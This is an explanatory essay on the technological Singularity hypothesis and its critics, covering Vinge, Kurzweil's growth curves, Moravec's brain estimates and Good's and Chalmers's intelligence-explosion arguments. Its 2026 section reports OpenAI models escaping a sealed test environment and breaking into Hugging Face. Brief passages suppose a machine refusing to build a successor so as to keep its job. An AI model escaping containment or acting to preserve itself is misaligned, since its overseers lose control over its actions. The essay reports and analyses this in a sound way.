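# The Singularity hypothesis and its critics: technical forecast or prophecy of its time

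## What is claimed and what the critics mean by prophecy

The technological Singularity is a hypothetical point at which machines surpass humans and technological change becomes too fast to control or foresee. People who expect it usually give one or both of two arguments. The trend argument is that computing hardware and software will keep improving as they have in the past until machines are more capable than humans. The self-improvement argument is that machines able to design better machines would set off a runaway rise in capability. Under both arguments, the expected result is a superintelligence, a machine that far exceeds humans in nearly all intellectual work.

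Some engineers are skeptical of this because they doubt that the hardware will keep improving. Historians, sociologists and scholars of religion point out instead that forecasts of imminent transformation are old, and that each is shaped by the hopes, interests and leading technology of its time. To them the Singularity looks more like prophecy than a technical forecast. The two sides often misunderstand each other, partly because people use "Singularity" for several different claims and "prophecy" for several different complaints. Even when the terms are clear, they disagree about four things: what a forecast's origin proves, how forecasts that gave dates have fared, whether the trends hold and compound, and whether belief in the forecast changes the outcome.

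### The word

In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a function breaks down, as 1/x does at zero. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958) applied the word to history in *John von Neumann*, an obituary of his friend and fellow mathematician. He recalled a conversation with von Neumann about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human affairs could not go on as before. Ulam was summarizing the conversation, not quoting it, so his account does not show which of them chose the word. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, first used it on a panel in 1982. In *Omni* magazine in January 1983, in a passage that the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry *Singularity* reprints, he called the coming transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the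 center of a black hole". In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA symposium, Vinge (1993) distinguished his idea from that of von Neumann, who seemed to him to have had ordinary progress in mind. For Vinge, the essence of the Singularity was superhuman intelligence. The inventor Ray Kurzweil (2005) popularized the word in *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*. He described the Singularity as a period rather than a moment, and expected humans to merge with their machines during it. He also quoted Ulam's sentence without its first words and attributed the rest to von Neumann.

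### Three versions of the claim

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) sorted views of the Singularity into three schools, each with a modest core claim and a much stronger one. He lists himself among the advocates of the third school, but his classification is useful whether or not one shares his view.

The school he calls Accelerating Change holds that technology feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much will change. People nonetheless expect about as much change ahead as they have seen in their own lifetimes. The strong form of the view claims that technological change follows smooth, typically exponential curves, so forecasters can predict with fair precision when new inventions will arrive, including artificial intelligence. Kurzweil, the best-known advocate, calls the underlying regularity the law of accelerating returns.

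Event Horizon is Vinge's school, named after the boundary of a black hole, past which an outside observer sees nothing. It holds that human brains have produced all technology so far, and that the future will become different in kind once technology improves on the human mind. Its strong claim is that nobody can know what a superhuman mind would do without being at least as clever, so the future beyond that point is absolutely unpredictable. Yudkowsky illustrates this with IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, since anyone who could predict its moves would have to play at its level. The example also exposes a weakness in the claim, because a spectator who could not predict a single move could still have predicted that Deep Blue would win.

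Intelligence Explosion takes its name from the statistician I. J. Good's 1965 description of a runaway rise in intelligence. The self-improvement argument predicts this rise because smarter minds can use their extra intelligence to make still smarter minds. The strong claim adds that each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction past its critical point, and that the process reaches superintelligence before physical limits stop it.

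Yudkowsky argues that the core claims support one another, while the strong claims tend to contradict one another. But the core claims mostly do not entail one another. Accelerating change does not imply machines smarter than people, since transport and energy use could speed up for centuries with humans still doing all the thinking. The horizon does not imply acceleration, because the future would be just as hard to predict if a superhuman mind arrived after a long stagnation. An intelligence explosion does imply the horizon's core claim, because it would produce superhuman minds. It also implies very fast change once machines start improving themselves, but it implies nothing about the pace of change in the centuries before. The horizon does not imply an explosion, since a machine could surpass its makers and still be unable to design a smarter one.

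The strong claims contradict one another. Suppose someone extends today's hardware curve past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to describe the year 2099. The horizon school holds that nobody can make that prediction, and the explosion school holds that the curve will have bent sharply upwards long before then. The explosion and horizon claims also conflict, because saying that self-improvement will run on to superintelligence is already a prediction about what superhuman minds will do. These differences matter for critics too, since refuting either Kurzweil's curves or Good's argument does not refute the other.

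Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, a report for policymakers from the London think tank Sapience Project, is more hopeful about a common core. He finds acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence in every careful account. But someone can accept some of these without the others. Eden's own example is the physicist Eric Chaisson, who accepts acceleration and superintelligence but sees no reason to rank the next step above earlier ones in the evolution of complex systems. Eden also separates two scenarios that are both called the Singularity, so a reader cannot tell from the word alone which one a writer means. In one, artificial minds overtake humans and may endanger them. In the other, humans enhance themselves and escape disease and ageing. Vinge had allowed for both in 1993, when he listed computers, networks, brain-computer interfaces and biology as possible routes.

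### Three shapes of growth

Much of the argument about trends concerns the shape of a curve. Exponential growth is growth at a constant percentage rate. In hyperbolic growth the percentage rate itself rises as the quantity gets larger. In logistic growth, whose graph is the S-curve, the rate falls towards zero as the quantity nears a limit. Take a quantity x that starts at 1 and grows at first by 10% a year, compounded continuously, with t for the number of years:

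- exponential: dx/dt = x/10, so x = e^(t/10)
- hyperbolic: dx/dt = x²/10, so x = 10/(10 − t)
- logistic, with a limit of 10: dx/dt = (x/9)(1 − x/10), so x = 10/(1 + 9e^(−t/9))

| Year | Exponential | Hyperbolic | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 1.22 | 1.25 | 1.22 |
| 5 | 1.65 | 2.00 | 1.62 |
| 9 | 2.46 | 10.00 | 2.32 |
| 10 | 2.72 | infinite | 2.52 |
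| 20 | 7.39 | none | 5.06 |
| 50 | 148 | none | 9.66 |

For the first two years, ordinary measurement error would make the curves hard to tell apart. The exponential and the logistic stay within 8% of each other for a decade, but by year 50 the exponential is fifteen times the logistic. Only the hyperbola reaches infinity at a finite date, here in year 10. No physical quantity becomes infinite, so even a hyperbola that fits past data well must fail by its final date.

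Kurzweil claims exponential growth, and in places "double" exponential growth, in which the exponent itself grows exponentially. Both give a finite number for every date, so his Singularity is not of this kind. He concedes that growth rates "will still be finite" and says only that change will appear to rupture history for people without enhancement. His Singularity is thus a judgement about how steep a curve must be before people can no longer follow it, and the mathematics does not determine the date. He also refers to "the knee of the curve", but an exponential curve has no knee, because the place where it seems to turn upwards moves with the scale of the graph. He explains why exponential growth surprises people late with a parable about lily pads that double every few days. They cover less than 1% of a lake when the owner leaves on holiday, and seven doublings later, a 128-fold increase,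 they cover all of it. The parable makes his point well, but the lilies have to stop spreading when the lake is full, as growth does at the end of an S-curve.

The most frequently cited trend is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years. That is growth of about 41% a year, 32-fold in ten years and roughly a thousandfold in twenty. Moore's law is a regularity in the record of one industry, not a law of physics. It also measures only the number of components, so an argument from this trend to more capable minds needs further premises.

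### Prophecy, and three separate charges

The critics use "prophecy" to mean a claim about where history is going, whatever people do. They distinguish it from a prediction, which may be bold but has stated conditions and can turn out to be wrong. The distinction draws heavily on the philosopher Karl Popper's attack on historicism, the belief that history follows laws that can be used to foretell its course.

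Vinge made both kinds of claim within a few pages in 1993. He wrote that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will", and that even governments in deadly fear of it could not stop progress towards it, because every advance in automation is too valuable to whoever gets it first. That is prophecy in the critics' sense, or close to it. But he also said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030. If the Singularity could not happen, he expected hardware performance to begin levelling off in the early 2000s, because engineers could not automate the complexity of design work, and no machine would ever "wake up". These are predictions that events could fairly easily prove wrong, so a critic who calls Vinge a prophet needs to specify which of his claims the label covers.

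A belief is historically situated when the time, place and social position of those who hold it shape its content and appeal. In his last years von Neumann sat on the US Atomic Energy Commission and chaired a committee on intercontinental missiles, so he had better reasons than most people to wonder whether human affairs could continue as they were. Vinge's 1983 piece grew partly out of his difficulty in writing fiction about the future. He could not set an intelligible story more than a century ahead unless he included a nuclear war to hold back progress, a solution that reflected the Cold War. True beliefs have such origins too, so the critics need a further argument to show that either man was wrong.

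Eden, who thinks the debate is legitimate, writes that many critics see the Singularity as a religious idea, and that mockers see it as yet another apocalyptic fantasy that springs from mysticism, fiction, cults and commercial interests. This summary combines at least three charges, which require different evidence.

Critics who say the forecast has a religious form are making a claim about its structure. They compare it with Christian expectations of the end times and find in both a sudden break in history and a release from death. Kurzweil, for example, promises that "our mortality will be in our own hands". Scholars can test the charge by comparing the texts closely. If it holds, it helps explain why the forecast attracts people, but it has no bearing on transistor counts. Yudkowsky was already tired of the charge in 2007, when he mocked "geek religion" as the reaction of people who had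 come across none of the three theses. That is a fair reply to a lazy version of the charge, but a scholar who knows all three theses can still make it.

The charge of recurrence is that people in each age have expected their own leading technology to remake the world. A list of those earlier forecasts can bear directly on the odds of this one, provided that the old cases resemble the new one and that they failed. The charge of interest is that some people gain when others believe the forecast. A company raising money has a motive to say that a historic change is near, which gives its listeners a reason to discount what it says, though much less reason to discount a measurement that outsiders can repeat. None of the charges implies the others, since a forecast could have the form of a religion but be new and make nobody rich, and a sales pitch could have no religious form.

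### The declarations of 2026

In 2026 several people who build AI began to speak of the Singularity in the present tense. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, closed Google's developer conference on 19 May by saying that "we're at the foothills of the singularity". *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about ‘singularity’* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that the line was deliberate. Hassabis told Albergotti that by the singularity he meant "the era that we're in", in which AI agents and coding tools are starting to work and parts of science and mathematics are speeding up.

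Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, went further in a podcast of 25 July, saying "We are now, like, in the singularity." Days earlier OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped a sealed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* reports that Elon Musk wrote on X that "we are in the Singularity", as he had been saying since January. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) records that he repeated the claim on 22 November. Two days earlier, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic had announced that he and its model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* described that proof as unverified. The AI researcher Yann LeCun answered Musk's mathematical test with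 a physical one, saying that there was still no car able to drive itself in all conditions.

These declarations don't all make the same claim. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, contrasts Altman's gradual transformation, which begins while daily life still seems normal, with Kurzweil's forecast of an unmistakable break, in which human-level AI arrives around 2029 and humans merge with computers around 2045. Altman's declaration comes nineteen years before Kurzweil's date for the merger. Hassabis uses "singularity" to mean the present era, and it is hard to think of anything that would prove his claim false.

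In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complains that none of the claimants has defined the term, then tests the common definitions. He argues that technology has not grown beyond human control, because people can still switch it off, and at Hugging Face OpenAI had started the exercise itself without its usual safeguards. He adds that humans have not merged with AI or lost all ability to foresee the future. To test Good's definition, a machine that far surpasses any human, Marcus lists ten feats that an AI as good as the best humans should manage and finds that current systems can do at most two. The list and the count are his own, and he made the count soon after Altman's podcast. He thinks superintelligence is possible but unlikely this decade, and calls Hassabis's "foothills" the safer word.

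In *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI*, Riemer and Peter (2026) disagree with Marcus on one point. They hold that the term has a precise meaning, which is that machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence and repeatedly improves itself. They argue that today's systems do neither. A model's parameters stay fixed after training, so the model that broke into Hugging Face learned nothing from doing so. This is correct, but it does not rule out the loop Good described, in which machines design their successors, because a machine can design a better machine without altering itself. Their stronger point is that humans still start every round of improvement. Axios is much more willing to take the declarations seriously, but it also reports that people still choose the research goals and check the results, and that the industry has not achieved full self-improvement.

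Riemer and Peter also deny that humans and machines can be ranked on a single scale of intelligence. AI already far exceeds people at some tasks and fails at others that any child can do, so in their view the question of which is more intelligent has no answer. This is an objection to the claim that machines have surpassed humans in general. It is a weaker objection to the hypothesis itself, because machines could come to outdo people at one kind of intellectual work after another even without such a scale.

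## The argument from hardware and software trends

The roboticist Hans Moravec expected machines to overtake people in one kind of work after another. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) pictured human abilities as a landscape, with arithmetic and rote memory in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and movement, hand-eye coordination and social life on the peaks. He compared computing power to a flood that had begun to cover the lowlands around 1950 and had reached the foothills by the time he wrote. He thought that at the pace of the 1990s it would cover the peaks within another half century.

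The trend argument turns this picture into a forecast:

1. The computing power that a fixed sum of money buys grows exponentially, and will go on doing so for some decades.
2. The human brain does a finite amount of computing, which people can estimate.
3. Software improves as faster hardware becomes affordable.
4. So machines will match human intelligence at about the time an affordable computer matches the brain, or not long after.
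5. Hardware will not stop improving at that point, so machines will then pass humans.

The growth rate and the brain estimate together give a date for the hardware. Turning that into a date for intelligence requires the premise about software.

### Moravec's estimate of the brain

Moravec started from the retina, because anatomists understand it unusually well and robot vision programs do a similar job. The retina makes about a million detections of edges and motion, ten times a second. A program needed about 100 instructions for each detection. To match the retina, a computer must therefore execute

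100 × 1,000,000 × 10 = 10⁹ instructions a second,

or 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second). Moravec took the brain to be about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 10¹⁴ instructions a second, or 100 million MIPS, for the whole brain.

This scaling assumes that other brain tissue does about as much computing for its volume as the retina does. It allows only 1,000 instructions a second for each of the brain's 100 billion neurons, which Moravec concedes is probably too few to simulate a real neuron. His figure is for efficient programs that imitate what groups of a thousand or so neurons do together. As a check he used Deep Blue, whose chess chips did the work of a 3-million-MIPS computer, a thirtieth of his figure for the brain. Deep Blue played about as well as the world champion, Garry Kasparov, so the estimate holds if Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower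 to chess. Moravec calls that plausible, but he had no separate measurement of it. The check adds little support because a tenth or a three-hundredth would have sounded plausible too.

For the date, Moravec asked when such a computer would cost about $1,000, since nobody would tie up a twenty-million-dollar supercomputer to imitate one person. Computers had doubled in capacity every two years after the war, every 18 months in the 1980s and every 12 months in the late 1990s. By his account individual AI programs had about 500 MIPS to work with in 1998. From there to 100 million MIPS is a 200,000-fold increase, or just under 18 doublings. If the estimate of the brain is too low by a factor of 1,000, machines need ten more:

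| Doubling time | Date if the brain needs 10¹⁴ | Date if it needs 10¹⁷ |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 2016 | 2026 |
| 18 months | 2024 | 2039 |
| 24 months | 2033 | 2053 |

Moravec's own estimate was the 2020s. The table shows why proponents of the trend argument are not very worried about how little we know about the brain: a thousandfold error delays their predicted date by only ten to twenty years. But the date is just as sensitive to the doubling time, and if growth levels off before hardware has improved by the missing factor of 1,000, hardware will never reach the required power.

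Moravec revised the inputs several times, as he recounts in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004). In 1974 he put the brain at 10¹² operations a second and thought that an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could build such a machine in ten years. In his book *Mind Children* (1988) he scaled up from the retina by number of neurons, got 10¹³, and expected a $10,000 computer to reach it by 2020 or 2030. He later scaled by volume instead, because neurons in the brain tend to be larger than those in the retina. This gave 10¹⁴, which he expected a $1,000 computer to reach by about 2030. The later forecast requires a hundred times as much computing per dollar as the one in *Mind Children*, at much the same date. Moravec explains that costs had begun to fall faster in the 1990s. That is a fair reason, though it is a little suspicious that the faster fall in costs offset the higher requirement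 so closely.

### Kurzweil's law and its equations

Moravec extrapolated a trend, and Kurzweil claimed to explain it. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he treated technology as a continuation of biological evolution and argued that every evolutionary process speeds up because it uses the methods it has already produced to make the next ones. As the process becomes more effective, it also attracts more resources, which speeds it up further.

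Kurzweil agrees that no single technology grows exponentially for ever, but argues that a series of technologies can. Each follows an S-curve and levels off when its method reaches its limits, and another then takes over. His main evidence is a chart of the speed per $1,000 of 49 twentieth-century calculators and computers. Electromechanical machines, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits follow one another up the same curve, so Moore's law covers only the fifth technology in the series. Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to take over. He also noticed that the curve bent upwards even on a logarithmic scale, where exponential growth makes a straight line. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950 and every two years between 1950 and 1966, and was doubling every year by 2001.

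He gives the mathematics in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*. Let W be the world's knowledge of how to build computers and V the computing speed that a unit of money buys. Then

- V = c₁W, because more knowledge makes faster computers;
- dW/dt = c₂V, because faster computers add to knowledge more quickly.

Together these give dW/dt = c₁c₂W, which is exponential growth. To get double exponential growth, Kurzweil adds the resources that people devote to computing, N, and assumes that they also grow exponentially, as N = c₃e^(c₄t). Knowledge then grows at the rate dW/dt = c₂NV, so its percentage growth rate is c₁c₂c₃e^(c₄t), which rises exponentially. The extra acceleration comes from the assumed growth in resources, not from the loop between knowledge and speed.

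Kurzweil calls V = c₁W a conservative assumption because inventions usually multiply one another's effects. *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 1999) models this multiplication as V = e^W. As long as people add to knowledge at a steady rate, computer speed follows an ordinary Moore's law. Once computers do the adding, speed becomes infinite at a finite date. Moravec thought e^W too optimistic, because new inventions often make old ones obsolete, but he found that even V = W² leads to infinite speed at a finite date. The table shows these cases, without constants, and adds one with diminishing returns.

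| Speed | Growth of knowledge | Result |
|---|---|---|
| V = W | dW/dt = V | exponential |
| V = W | dW/dt = NV, with N growing exponentially | double exponential |
| V = W² | dW/dt = 1 + V | hyperbolic near the end, infinite at a finite date |
| V = e^W | dW/dt = 1 (people only) | V exponential |
| V = e^W | dW/dt = V (computers only) | V hyperbolic |
| V = √W | dW/dt = V | W grows as the square of time |

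Kurzweil's modest-looking assumption keeps the growth in his model finite. He rejects the curves that reach infinity because matter and energy appear to be finite, and because a double exponential fits the data. In the last row, knowledge and speed still feed each other, yet growth is slower than any exponential, so feedback alone does not produce accelerating returns. The result depends on how much each addition to knowledge increases speed, which Kurzweil infers from the past trend. His equations describe that trend well enough, but they give no independent reason to expect it to continue.

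### How Kurzweil reaches 2029 and 2045

In the appendix Kurzweil fits a formula to the twentieth-century data. With S for calculations per second per $1,000 and Y for the year,

log₁₀ S = 6 × 3.4^((Y − 1900)/100) − 11.

Kurzweil estimated that reproducing the function of each region of the brain would take 10¹⁶ calculations a second, which, by the formula, $1,000 would buy in 2023. Simulating the important details of every neuron and connection would take about 10¹⁹, a thousand times as much. Because the formula's doubling time keeps shrinking, $1,000 would buy that only eight years later, in about 2031. Matching the whole human race, which Kurzweil counted as ten billion brains, would take 10²⁶, which $1,000 would buy in 2049.

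Kurzweil is best known for two other predictions. By 2029, as quoted in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), an AI will "do everything that any human being can do", and by 2045 people will have multiplied their intelligence "a billion fold" by merging with machines. The six years between 2023 and 2029 leave time to develop the software. Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that brain-scale hardware was necessary but not sufficient, and that the most promising way to get the software was to copy the brain. Researchers would begin by slicing and scanning frozen brains, and by 2030 they would be able to send robots the size of blood cells through the capillaries of living ones.

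Readers can roughly reconstruct Kurzweil's figure of a billion from the appendix, where he puts spending on computing at about a trillion dollars a year. If $1,000 buys the computing power of the human race in 2049, a trillion dollars buys a billion times that. In 2045 the same sum would buy only about 24 million times that power, though spending would have grown by then. The year 2045 is therefore a round date near the point where steeply rising computing power crosses a threshold that Kurzweil chose.

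His 2024 book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, keeps both dates (JD Supra, 2024) but changes the assumptions behind them. Kurzweil now estimates that the brain performs 10¹⁴ calculations a second, the same as Moravec's figure. According to Live Forever Club's notes on the book, he had already argued for that number in a 1993 debate with the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. He also describes the curve differently. In 2001 he stressed that it was not a straight line on a logarithmic graph, but in a Science Friday radio interview about the new book he called it "an absolutely straight line".

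In Next Big Idea Club's *What Merging with AI Could Mean for Humanity*, Kurzweil says that a dollar bought 0.000007 calculations a second in 1939 and buys half a trillion today. That is about 56 doublings in 85 years, or one every 18 months. At that steady pace, it would take 50 years for the computing power that $1,000 buys to grow from one brain's worth to ten billion, whereas his 2005 formula allowed 26. The new figures also imply that one brain's worth of computing cost about $200 in 2024. If so, the hardware was already cheap and the wait until 2029 must be for software, yet Kurzweil told Science Friday that he got the date from the price chart.

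### From computing power to intelligence

Vinge's 1993 argument does not depend on an estimate of the brain's computing power. He described four routes to superhuman intelligence. Computers might become superhumanly intelligent, or large networks might do so together with their users. People might become so closely linked to computers that they counted as superhuman, or biologists might find ways to improve the human brain. Vinge based his forecast largely on the hardware trend, but the routes depend to different degrees on the premise about software. A person linked to a computer starts with a mind that already works, and the biological route could succeed even if chips stopped improving.

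The premise is essential for machines that think on their own, and Moravec defended it with the history of his own field. Computers became 100,000 times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, but AI researchers had about 1 MIPS throughout, because their budgets shrank as fast as computers got cheaper. He blamed this for thirty years of slow progress. Chess was an exception because computer companies lent their best machines for the publicity, and chess programs kept improving until they beat the world champion. After 1990 the power available to other AI programs doubled every year, and they soon began to read print, take dictation and drive long distances.

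This is decent evidence that a lack of hardware held AI back. It is weaker evidence that hardware was all that was missing, because chess has exact rules and a clear winner and may have been an easier problem. Moravec's adviser, the AI pioneer John McCarthy, thought that computers were already fast enough and that AI needed theoretical breakthroughs. Even Moravec expected the software to take longer than the hardware. In *Rise of the Robots* he predicts that machines will start to rival human intelligence by 2050, some twenty years after his date for affordable hardware.

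Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, makes this point with an idea adapted from Vinge, that a dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess. He also quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker's view that processing power "is not a pixie dust that magically solves all your problems". He cites what Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen called the complexity brake as a difficulty for the plan to copy the brain: the more deeply scientists study a natural system, the more specialized knowledge they need for each further step.

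Yet Walsh, an AI researcher, expected superhuman machines within 30 or 40 years. He also credits the recent success of deep learning, in which programs learn from examples through many-layered networks, mainly to larger networks and data sets, both of which need more computing power. His account therefore supports Moravec more than his dog example suggests. Speed is not the same as intelligence, but researchers needed it to get good results from the methods they had.

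Walsh has a better objection to the idea that exponential hardware growth means runaway intelligence. Whether intelligence grows exponentially depends on the scale used to measure it, and exponential growth on one scale is a straight line on a logarithmic one. By Moravec's account, chess programs took forty years to climb from the bottom of human ability to the top, while the number of move sequences they could explore rose ten-million-fold. Their skill improved at closer to a steady pace despite this enormous increase in computing power. If other abilities improve in the same way, machines could surpass humans without the change ever becoming too fast to follow.

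### The milestone charts

Kurzweil extends his law well beyond computers. Charts in the first chapter of *The Singularity Is Near* plot the time between major events from the beginning of life to the present, and the gaps shrink steadily. The data come from Theodore Modis, a physicist and professional forecaster, who objected to their use. In *The Singularity Myth*, Modis (2006) points out that Kurzweil presents fifteen lists of milestones as independent when only twelve were. Of the other three, one had reached Modis without dates, so he supplied them himself, another consisted of his own guesses, and the last was an average of thirteen of the other lists.

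In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012), Modis raises a simpler worry about his own work. People remember recent events better than distant ones, and he thinks this might be enough to explain the whole pattern. Someone once told him that he should have counted Facebook as a milestone because it was just as important as the Internet.

Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025), in *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, fitted curves to two lists of milestones. They found that the rate of milestones rises hyperbolically, towards infinity in 2029 on one list and 2027 on the other. Fading memory would produce a curve of the same shape. If the number of events that people consider important falls in proportion to their distance in the past, milestones will seem to crowd together just before the present, whenever the list is drawn up. Bellina and colleagues attribute the pattern instead to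 the combining of existing things into new ones. But they warn that the infinity appears only when separate events are treated as a continuous flow. When the events are counted step by step, growth is explosive but finite at every date. They found only exponential growth since 1900 in US patents, a record that does not depend on anyone's memory.

These criticisms weaken Kurzweil's claim that computing follows a law as old as life, but they don't undermine his dates, because those come from the computing chart, which records measured speeds and prices.

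### Modis and the S-curve

Modis also objects to the computing trend itself. He argues that growth under competition, such as that of rabbits in a fenced field, is proportional both to what has already grown and to the room that is left. Such growth looks exponential at first but, in his view, always turns out to be an S-curve. Kurzweil had answered this kind of criticism in 2001, arguing that although rabbits run out of grass, technology creates better tools for its next stage, and a new method replaces an exhausted one. He accepted that matter and energy ultimately limit computing, but did not expect it to come near that limit this century.

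Modis replies that a series of S-curves can itself level off. Chemists discovered the stable elements in four waves and Italians built their railways in three, and in each case the waves together formed one larger S-curve. He is right that a succession of technologies need not go on forever, but Kurzweil agrees that there is a ceiling, so they disagree about how far away it is.

Modis tries to calculate how much further a trend that still looks exponential can grow. When an S-curve has reached 13% of its ceiling, the matching exponential is already 15% above it, a gap that he thinks most people would notice. A trend that still looks exponential therefore has at least a sevenfold increase to come. To get a maximum, Modis assumes that nothing can have a serious impact on society before it has reached a tenth of its final size. Computers have already had such an impact, so in his view they can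 grow only about tenfold more. Moore's law shows that the assumption is wrong. With transistor counts doubling every two years, the chips of 1992 had about a thousandth as many transistors as those of 2012, yet computers had already changed offices, banks and factories by 1992.

His criticism of the double exponential was stronger. In 2006 he argued that Kurzweil found it only by dividing the rising speed of processors by their falling price. He expected both to level off, so he saw no reason for the upward bend to last, and by 2024 Kurzweil was describing the trend as a straight line.

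Modis's own forecasts have had mixed results. He fitted an S-curve to data up to 1988 and predicted that AIDS would account for at most 2.3% of all deaths in the United States. The figures followed the curve until about 1995, after which better medicines reduced the number of deaths. He also wrote that American internet use had already reached its ceiling at 72% of the population, but the share has since risen to about 90%. He had allowed that a new S-curve might begin after a decade or so of slow growth, so he could attribute the later rise to a new curve. In that case, 72% was the ceiling of only one curve, and Kurzweil had never denied that individual curves have ceilings.

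## The argument from self-improving machines

The trend argument depends on past growth continuing, so Kurzweil looked for a law that would keep it going. Eden places him among several writers, the earliest from 1904, who tried to explain many kinds of acceleration by a single law of nature. The self-improvement argument depends instead on a feedback loop in which machines take over the design of machines and each improvement makes them better at finding the next. It does not depend on how fast technology advanced before the loop starts, so any date for the Singularity has to come from another source.

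### Good's ultraintelligent machine

Good (1966), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, a paper that many writers date to 1965, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. His reasoning has three steps:

1. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
2. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
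3. Those machines could design better ones again, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

The first such machine would therefore be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) explains why the second step leads to the third. A machine that is better than humans at design can design something better than the best machine humans can design. If humans designed that machine, it can therefore design something better than itself.

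Good still had to assume that people could build the first ultraintelligent machine. He granted that a machine with only ordinary human abilities would not be worth its price, but thought that if engineers could build one, they could probably get ultraintelligence for double the cost. He also considered a machine that refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job. He answered that it could go on improving itself by adding new equipment. He expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, but neither that date nor the size of each improvement follows from the three steps. Even if every machine in the series designed a better one, the improvements could shrink so quickly that the series never got far.

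### From AI to AI++

Chalmers set out to make the argument precise enough for opponents to say which part they reject. He distinguishes three levels. AI is at least as intelligent as an average human. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, his term for superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. He then argues from three premises:

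1. People will create AI within centuries.
2. AI+ will follow AI within decades.
3. AI++ will follow AI+ within decades.

He chose these periods to be cautious and did not rely on hardware trends. In 2010 he thought the main obstacle was software, because nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms.

Each premise holds only if there are no defeaters, Chalmers's term for anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. Examples include nuclear war, a ban on research and a lack of interest. He limits the term because the conclusion would be almost trivially true if it covered everything that might prevent a singularity. He thinks motives are the most likely defeaters. People may decide not to build AI+, or AI+ may decide that creating a successor is against its interests. He is less sure that a ban would last.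 When he discussed the question with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, they agreed that the US government would not try to prevent AI, for fear that a foreign power would build it first.

Chalmers gives two arguments for the first premise. The first is that the brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so designers with foresight should be able to do it faster. He concedes that evolution may have needed enormous luck, or a history too complex to repeat. He measures intelligence by behaviour alone, so the argument does not depend on whether the machines are conscious.

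The second premise requires an extendible method of making intelligent systems, meaning one that people can easily improve to make more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction regularly produces human-level intelligence, but it is not obviously extendible, because improving the act of reproduction does not make children more intelligent. Copying a brain is similarly limited, because beyond a certain point a more accurate copy is no more intelligent than the original. Chalmers expects programs that learn or evolve to be extendible, since researchers can improve the algorithm or run it for longer. If the first AI is a copied brain, he expects it to help researchers find an extendible method.

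The third premise contains the loop. Let δ be the ratio of the first AI+'s intelligence to its creator's. If every machine can design a successor at least δ times as intelligent as itself, the series eventually passes any level of intelligence, including that of AI++. This depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. The thesis need only hold for one type of machine that people can build, and only for the required number of generations. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, a hundredfold increase takes 49 generations.

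Chalmers also restates the argument without relying on the idea of general intelligence, which partly answers Riemer and Peter's complaint that humans and machines cannot be ranked on one scale. He replaces intelligence with any ability that helps a system create others with more of the same ability, as programming perhaps does. If programming ability does increase in this way, it will explode, and so will any other ability that rises with it. Which abilities would rise with it is an open question, though he finds it easier to believe that science would be among them than happiness.

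### When the loop runs away

The proportionality thesis concerns the size of each step. The speed of the whole process also depends on how long each step takes. In a 1996 article that he later marked as obsolete, Yudkowsky supposed that computing speed doubles after every two years of the designers' own working time. Once machines with human-level ability do the designing, their first doubling takes two years. They then think twice as fast, so they do the next two years of work in one year and the two after that in six months. The total is

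2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years,

because each doubling uses up half of the time that is left. Infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Chalmers adds that if each generation were also 10% more intelligent than the last, intelligence would pass every finite level in the same four years. He accepts that the laws of physics rule this out, and claims only that the process might push speed and intelligence to their physical limits, which are probably far above those of the brain.

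The sum assumes that the hundredth doubling takes no more work than the first. Chalmers also describes a series in which a 10% gain leads to a gain of only 5% in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. The product 1.10 × 1.05 × 1.025 × … is about 1.21, so the machines never get more than about 21% above their starting level, however many generations they design. Walsh gives a similar example, in which each improvement is half the size of the last and the system never exceeds double its original intelligence.

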